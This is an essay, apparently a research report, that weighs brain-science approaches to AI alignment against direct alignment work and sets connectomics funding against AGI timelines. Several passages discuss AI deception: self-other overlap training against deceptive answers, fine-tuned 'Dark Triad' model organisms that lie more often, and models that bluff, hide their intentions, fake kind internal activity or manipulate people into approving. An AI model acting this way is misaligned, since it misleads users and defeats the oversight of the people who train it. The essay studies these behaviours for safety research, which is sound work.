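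The study compared overlap training only with a prompt asking for honesty, so the results do not show whether it works better than ordinary training on honest answers. In Gemma, overlap did not increase across the layers measured first. It increased only across a different set that was measured later. Larger models improved more, but the three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. All three are far behind the leading models of December 2026.

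Later training might also undo the effect. In the learning example above, an innate signal maintained concern for the friend, but nothing comparable maintains the overlap in a language model once overlap training ends. If the next round of training rewards successful bluffing, it could lead the model to separate self from other again. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing models that conceal their intentions for long periods, which would be a much harder test than one question from a burglar.

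### Tests and data from cognitive science

Researchers can borrow from the study of minds without recording neurons. Most of the experiments on bias, cooperation and conformity in language models began as experiments on people. Human behaviour can also be training data. In one project that Mineault and colleagues describe, volunteers clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object in it. Vision models trained to attend to those parts relied less on fragile details and resisted some adversarial attacks better.

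Psychologists also distinguish between abilities that are easy to confuse. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) tested language models on cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Scores on cognitive empathy rose with model size, but the models scored significantly below people on affective empathy.

The affective result is hard to interpret because it comes from a questionnaire about one's own feelings. Such questionnaires are questionable even for people, and a language model's answers may reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself. The cognitive result is more useful as a warning. Con artists also need to know what people feel, so a rising score does not mean that larger models care more about their users.

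Human personality research may also help predict which bad traits appear together. Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) the Dark Triad. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) gave models these traits through narrow fine-tuning, as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. Before tuning, the models told harmful lies about 34 per cent of the time when they had the opportunity. The average rose to about 48 per cent across the tuned models and 54 per cent in the narcissistic ones.

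Among the human participants, too, this kind of lying was most closely related to narcissism. The match suggests that a developer who notices one of these traits in a model should check for the others. But results varied widely within each group of models, and the pattern may have a different cause in models than in people. A model trained on many descriptions of narcissists could reproduce it by imitation.

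### How much would carry over to AI

Language models are not built like brains, which matters more for some proposals than for others. Self-other overlap needs only activations to compare, and every neural network has those. Byrnes's programme depends much more on AI resembling the brain, and a base model has nothing like a hypothalamus. If a base model acts kindly, it may be continuing text the way a kind person would.

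Reasoning models and agents are a little closer to Byrnes's picture, because rewards shape more of their behaviour. But those rewards are usually based on a finished answer or task, whereas human social rewards depend on what a person is thinking at the time. Reproducing human social rewards in an AI system would require a reliable way to read its thoughts during training, and would give it an incentive to produce internal activity that merely looks kind. In February 2026, Byrnes published what he called a "highly contingent" defence of training that uses such readings.

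Human decency might also not survive a large gain in power. Most people live among others of similar strength who can refuse to deal with them, retaliate or call the police. Advanced AI might face no such limits, so the relevant human evidence is how people treat those who cannot resist. Slave owners had the same innate sympathy as everyone else but often ignored the suffering in front of them. The desire for approval might also fail to restrain a powerful system, which could stop caring what people think or manipulate them into approving.

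Byrnes has pointed out that people already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will do. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because children inherit the whole set of human drives, gain power slowly and remain roughly as strong as one another, while an AI system might have an edited selection of those drives and run as thousands of copies. Mineault and colleagues add that two kinds of creature that want the same things may end up fighting over them, so they would rather give AI a complementary role than reproduce human motives exactly.

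Finally, researchers may know too little about the relevant mechanisms to copy them. In his essay for The Transmitter, Mineault lists three abilities that remain poorly understood: resisting adversarial examples, balancing competing rewards and simulating other people's minds in order to cooperate. Neuroscientists still don't fully understand even the primary visual cortex, one of the best-studied parts of the brain. Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that neuroscientists did not know what 85 per cent of it was doing. The circuits behind compassion lie deeper in the brain and have been studied much less.

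Some of Byrnes's ideas can be tested before anyone finds those circuits. A researcher could give simulated agents a reward that falls whenever they observe another agent suffering, then let them choose between helping and looking away. If they learned to look away, as he predicts, the researcher could add a reward for approval and see whether they started to help. The researcher could then make some agents much stronger than the rest and see whether the stronger ones kept helping when nobody could punish them for stopping.

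## Whether to invest in brain science or in direct alignment work

Copying the useful parts of the brain would take money and skilled people, and AI safety is short of both. Both could go instead to direct alignment work, which means training, testing and inspecting existing AI systems. People who favour brain science often appeal to differential technology development, the idea of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. By that standard, a discovery about the brain is worth funding if it does more to make AI safe than to make it powerful, and if it comes in time.

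### Why a map of the brain might favour safety

Connectomics maps which neurons in a brain connect to which, and the finished map is called a connectome. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain that these maps are hard to make because a neuron may connect to thousands of others, many of them far away, and the human brain has trillions of synapses, the junctions between neurons.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that better connectomics would probably reduce the risk from AI. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. In his view, a wiring map of the learning part would mostly show what one animal had learned and little about how it learned, much as the parameters of a trained language model reveal little about the training procedure. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains hundreds of small innate circuits with specific jobs, so a map of its wiring would be much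 closer to what researchers want to know.

If this is right, the same technique would reveal a lot about where social motives come from but little about how to build a better learner. Byrnes cares about the order of discovery because a developer who understood the learning part first could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is on course to understand the learning part first, since almost all of its best researchers with a talent for algorithms study that part.

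In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask the US government for $150 million over five years to map five whole brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so comparing their reward circuits might show which wiring goes with which social behaviour. But with only one brain from most of the species, it would be hard to tell differences between species from differences between individuals.

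A mouse connectome once looked likely to cost a billion dollars or more. Marblestone and Payne expect the price to fall to about $30 million, thanks to faster microscopes, a chemical method that swells tissue so light microscopes can see finer detail, and software that traces neurons through the images. They have a motive for optimism, since Payne leads a non-profit that develops this technology and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind it. Their schedule is also ambitious, with a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain, in the first year and a complete male mouse connectome by the end of the second. A software engineer who worked on the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, released in 2023, thought a mouse might take roughly a decade and called even that somewhat optimistic. People still had to correct the software's tracing by hand, which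 was the main delay.

*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general reason to study brains. Most alignment research aims to give an AI system good values, or keep it under control, without a finished example to copy. The human brain is such an example, so researchers could use experiments to learn how it produces values without first settling what values are. A commenter objected that a brain's values may suit its circumstances only because those circumstances shaped them, and that the fit might disappear if the same machinery were put into a mind hundreds of times larger. The reply was that most people would still not want to kill their friends and family, and that finding out what such wishes depend on is a technical problem.

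### Research that could make AI more dangerous

Byrnes's argument supports mapping particular parts of the brain much more than it supports neuroscience in general. He hopes nobody works out the brain's learning methods soon, because a delay would leave more time for alignment research. If most talented researchers study those methods, most of a general funding increase would go to the work he would like to slow down.

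Companies are ready to use what such research finds. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to build AI models inspired by the human brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to cut the power that AI uses, and says a server-grade graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as a brain. Cheaper computation would probably also make AI more capable. Any map published for safety researchers would also be available to Flourish, whose $500 million is more than three times the whole budget that Marblestone and Payne requested.

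Defenders of brain science can answer that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. But a field too slow to speed up AI may also be too slow to make it safe, a criticism of traditional neuroscience that Mineault and colleagues call common and justified. Byrnes's reply is better because it doesn't depend on speed. He accepts that some brain research is dangerous but argues that connectomics mostly produces other kinds of knowledge.

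### The trouble with half an emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. An emulated person would have human motives from the start, and could think quickly, run as several copies and help with alignment research. People worried about AI have therefore often hoped that emulation would come before other kinds of advanced AI, though few have expected it to.

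A connectome alone is not enough to build a brain emulation. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for decades but have not emulated the worm faithfully. The diagram leaves out how strongly each connection works, which chemical signals a neuron responds to and how its genes change its behaviour over hours or days. Researchers can't decide which of these details matter until they understand what the brain is doing. Byrnes thinks that by then somebody could use that understanding to build brain-like AI without copying anyone's brain.

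Some critics therefore regard emulation research as harmful on balance. They argue that it would become dangerous long before it produced any benefit, which requires a copy faithful enough to share a person's values. A team that had emulated half of what makes a brain intelligent would have nothing it could trust, but AI companies could take the working half and improve it by ordinary training. They think research that stalled partway would therefore leave the world worse off.

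Teams could use machine learning to fill the gaps in a partial emulation, but this would weaken the case that the emulation is safe. For example, a copy might reproduce a person's reactions for 30 seconds but use an artificial learning method in place of the brain's own. It might behave like the person at first and then become less like them as it learned. A copy that didn't learn would avoid this problem but would be much less useful, because it could not form new concepts or long-term memories.

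Supporters reply that a secret project could in theory complete a full emulation before releasing anything, but a large scientific project is difficult to keep secret for many years. Byrnes suggests the more practical step of finishing human connectomes before anyone understands the learning methods. Emulation would probably still not arrive first, but it might come close. Emulation research would also have less left to reveal if a company had already discovered those methods.

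The critics' argument is strongest against projects that try to reproduce intelligence piece by piece. It applies less to mapping the hypothalamus, though the same microscopes and software can also map the cortex.

### Studying networks or behaviour instead

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every activation in an open model, change one, rerun the same input and compare the results, then repeat this on a thousand identical copies. Nobody can do this with a human brain. In the discussion under *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a commenter suggested that this makes the same problem easier to solve in machine-learning systems. The post's author agreed and gave it as a reason to work on such systems, but added that the choice would be different with access to a neuroscience laboratory and the right skills.

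The main promise of brain science is to show what good values would look like inside a network, which access to the network's internals does not reveal. But researchers can make progress without a complete answer. They can test whether changing a model's activations makes it more honest, as in the self-other overlap experiments, even if they know little about how honesty works in people.

Behavioural science also competes with brain science for funding. For decades, psychologists have studied what people value, how values differ between cultures and when people cooperate. Asking someone a few questions about moral decisions costs about $5, while an hour in an fMRI scanner costs about $500 and produces data that are hard to interpret. Some psychologists complain that brain scans have mostly shown where processing happens in the brain and revealed little about what that processing does.

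Behavioural research is the better investment for measuring human values and testing AI systems, but only brain research is likely to find the innate reward circuits Byrnes is looking for. Surveys and games show how people behave after a lifetime of learning, so they cannot easily separate an innate reward for a friend's happiness from a learned habit. A designer who wanted to build that reward into an AI system would need to know the difference.

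### What each field receives

The most widely useful figure for neuroscience is a 2022 estimate that governments and non-profits worldwide spent about $20 billion a year. The large programmes it lists add up to much less, so the total depends partly on a guess about other spending. About $4 billion a year went to developing non-drug tools for observing or altering the brain, but this includes investment by companies, so not all of it is part of the $20 billion.

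According to the estimate, almost no effort had the stated aim of developing the safest or most beneficial neurotechnologies first, and almost no neurotechnologists were working on AI safety. This supports the common claim that hardly any of the money is meant for AI safety, although nobody checked the $20 billion grant by grant. The figures are also four years old and predate several of the programmes discussed here.

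Funding for direct alignment work is harder to total, partly because AI companies do much of it themselves. In one large funding call in 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough.

Programmes that join the two fields are smaller. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), but the money was for four areas of AI safety. The Amaranth Foundation has given or committed more than $50 million in recent years, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Its grants fund research on ageing as well as neuroscience, so only part of the money goes to work on AI.

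Neglect makes a field more attractive only if the neglected work could succeed in time. For brain science, that is the main dispute.

### Decades for neurotechnology, years for AI

Neurotechnology has usually taken a long time to reach people. Surgeons first implanted electrodes to restore hearing in 1957, and US regulators approved cochlear implants for adults in 1984. In 1980, researchers conceived of recording from the brain's cortex with many electrodes, but as of 2022 no company had approval to sell such a device. The 2022 estimate, based on histories like these, was that new neurotechnologies take about 30 years to have large effects, with a range of one to five decades.

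AI safety could benefit sooner, because a useful brain recording might need only a few volunteers. According to the estimate, neurotechnologies then in development might help AI safety in 10 to 20 years with a concerted effort, or between 2032 and 2042.

Current forecasts for AI are much shorter. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The midpoint of his forecast moved about four years earlier in ten months. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

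His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg saw a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He was still comfortable with the 50 per cent estimate in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If minimal AGI arrives around the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between about 2030 and 2034 on his estimate.

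Both men help lead a company that is trying to build AGI, so evidence about the pace of progress is useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, though it was very unsure of that share.

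The finding has other limits. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

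People draw very different timelines from the same events. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* in June 2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade. METR had not yet published its evidence of acceleration, but that evidence comes from one company and does not directly measure the distance to AGI.

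### Would a ten-year project finish in time?

A simple model shows how much depends on these forecasts. Assume that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it has not arrived already. If M is the median number of years until it arrives and T is the number of years a project needs, the chance that the project finishes first is

0.5^(T / M)

With a median of five years, a ten-year project's chances halve twice, to 25 per cent. Five years is a compromise between Hassabis's forecast and the dates implied by Legg's. The table compares this baseline with other assumptions, all starting now.

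| Assumption | Median years to advanced AI (M) | Project length (T) | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's forecast | 2.5 | 10 | 6% |
| Baseline | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| Baseline after a three-year pause | 8 | 10 | 38% |
| AI progress at half the speed | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| AI speeds up the neuroscience | 5 | 7 | 38% |
| Half-speed AI progress and faster neuroscience | 10 | 7 | 62% |

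In the pause row, AI progress stops for three years while the project continues, so the project risks coming second in only seven of its ten years. The half-speed row is roughly what would happen if the baseline included an industry-wide doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic, and that doubling then went away.

A slowdown is possible, and some of the companies that would have to take part have endorsed the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in an essay on 12 September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Legg called a slowdown worth considering. But METR, whose assessment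 ran until late October, still found progress at about twice the old rate.

AI could also speed up the neuroscience. *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026) describes AI agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and design experiments. One such agent already matches the best methods for predicting neural activity. But experiments on living brains remain slow and expensive, whereas agents can test an idea about computer code cheaply and within seconds.

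The table is therefore based on the assumption that only part of the project speeds up. If four of the ten years are analysis and six are experiments, and AI makes the analysis four times as fast, the project takes seven years. Even instant analysis would leave six years of experiments, and the chance of finishing first would rise only to 44 per cent. Mineault proposes moving as much of the work as possible onto computers by collecting large atlases of the brain and building digital twins that agents can experiment on, though somebody still has to collect the atlases.

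These rows are linked. AI good enough to transform neuroscience is also good enough to speed up AI research, so the worlds with the fastest neuroscience probably have the shortest deadlines too. Brain science would benefit most if developers slowed development of their leading models while neuroscientists kept using the models they already had.

The assumption of an equal chance each year also matters. If the yearly chance starts low and rises steadily, with the same five-year median, a ten-year project finishes first only 6 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the median raises the project's chances. With an equal chance each year, someone who thinks medians of 2.5 and 10 years are equally plausible should give the project 28 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the 10-year median.

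None of these figures includes the chance that the project fails scientifically. If one such project in three would produce something useful for alignment, the baseline falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. The project could still be worth funding, because a small chance of a very valuable result can justify the expense. With a median of five years, it would need to be about 3.5 times as valuable as a one-year direct alignment project that is equally likely to succeed scientifically. It would need to be about 12 times as valuable with Hassabis's median, and less than twice as valuable with a median of ten years.

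Brain science could still be useful even if it is unfinished when AGI arrives. Minimal AGI might come several years before anything more powerful, and people might still be in charge and deciding how to train its successors. *Neuroscience and Alignment* predicts that if developers keep early advanced AI under control, they will want it to study human values in the brain. A map from a half-finished brain project could then save years of work. This depends on direct alignment work having succeeded well enough to keep those early systems under control.

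### What a company and two funders did

AE Studio, a software consultancy, faced this choice with its own profits. In 2016 it set out to spend them on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer, hoping they would eventually make people wise and capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. In late 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced that it had changed its mind because AI timelines were shortening, and that it would expand its direct work on alignment.

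About half of the ten research ideas the company listed still drew on neuroscience, including training AI on neural signals instead of clicks and using advanced AI to speed up work on brain-computer interfaces. Its researchers later published the self-other overlap experiments in 2024, which could be run without better brain recordings.

This is one company's judgement, and its machine learning skills made the move easier than it would be for a microscopy laboratory. Still, AE Studio had strong reasons to want its original plan to work, and it changed course three years before the forecasts of late 2026.

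The Foresight Institute responded to the same pressure by favouring cheaper, faster projects. Through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, it seeks practical methods over "costly long-term research" and asks for "lo-fi" brain emulations, which imitate how people think and behave without reproducing the brain's full structure. It also announced that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. It gave no reason, so the change is not evidence that the research failed.

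Lo-fi emulation might fit a short deadline, but it copies only some of what people do and fills in the rest by other means, so it isn't guaranteed to copy their values. Critics raise this objection to all partial emulations. A funder who takes both the deadline and the objection seriously would do better to support lo-fi models as tools for studying behaviour than as the basis of a powerful AI system.

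The Amaranth Foundation published Mineault's essay on its blog as a guide to what funders should prioritise. If AI agents make analysis easy, measurements become the scarce resource, and Mineault wants atlases detailed enough to answer questions that their makers did not foresee. He also wants the people who will analyse the data to help design the experiments. An atlas that covers only the cortex would do little for Byrnes's programme, so a funder interested in safety would have to insist that it also cover the hypothalamus and brainstem.

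### The choice at the margin

The world can have both brain science and alignment research. A funder only has to decide where the next million dollars should go, which depends on what that money would otherwise fund. Moving 1 per cent of the estimated $20 billion neuroscience budget towards research on the circuits behind social behaviour would supply $200 million a year without taking anything from alignment research. Marblestone and Payne's entire five-year plan would cost less than that.

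If AI safety donors paid for the five brains from their existing funds, however, they would give up $150 million that could pay for nearly four funding calls the size of Open Philanthropy's. With a median forecast of five years to advanced AI, that choice is hard to justify unless the donor thinks brain circuits are far more promising than the alternatives. A donor who expects AGI to take 15 years could reasonably disagree.

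The two fields also mostly do not compete for staff, because most neurotechnology needs biologists, biomedical engineers and experts in medical devices, few of whom would otherwise work on alignment. The people who have to choose are those who could do either, such as a neuroscientist who writes good machine-learning code. For someone starting a doctorate, the training alone could take longer than the five-year median, though computational work on artificial networks would remain useful in either field.

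Some projects are worth doing whether one expects advanced AI soon or later. Methods for tracing circuits can help researchers understand both brains and language models, and researchers can quickly test the methods on the models. Experiments with simulated agents can test theories of social reward without new recordings. Maps of reward circuits take longer, but they could lead to medical treatments even if advanced AI arrives first. IFP's essay mentions autism, schizophrenia and depression, in which long-range wiring may differ although the brain's overall anatomy looks normal.
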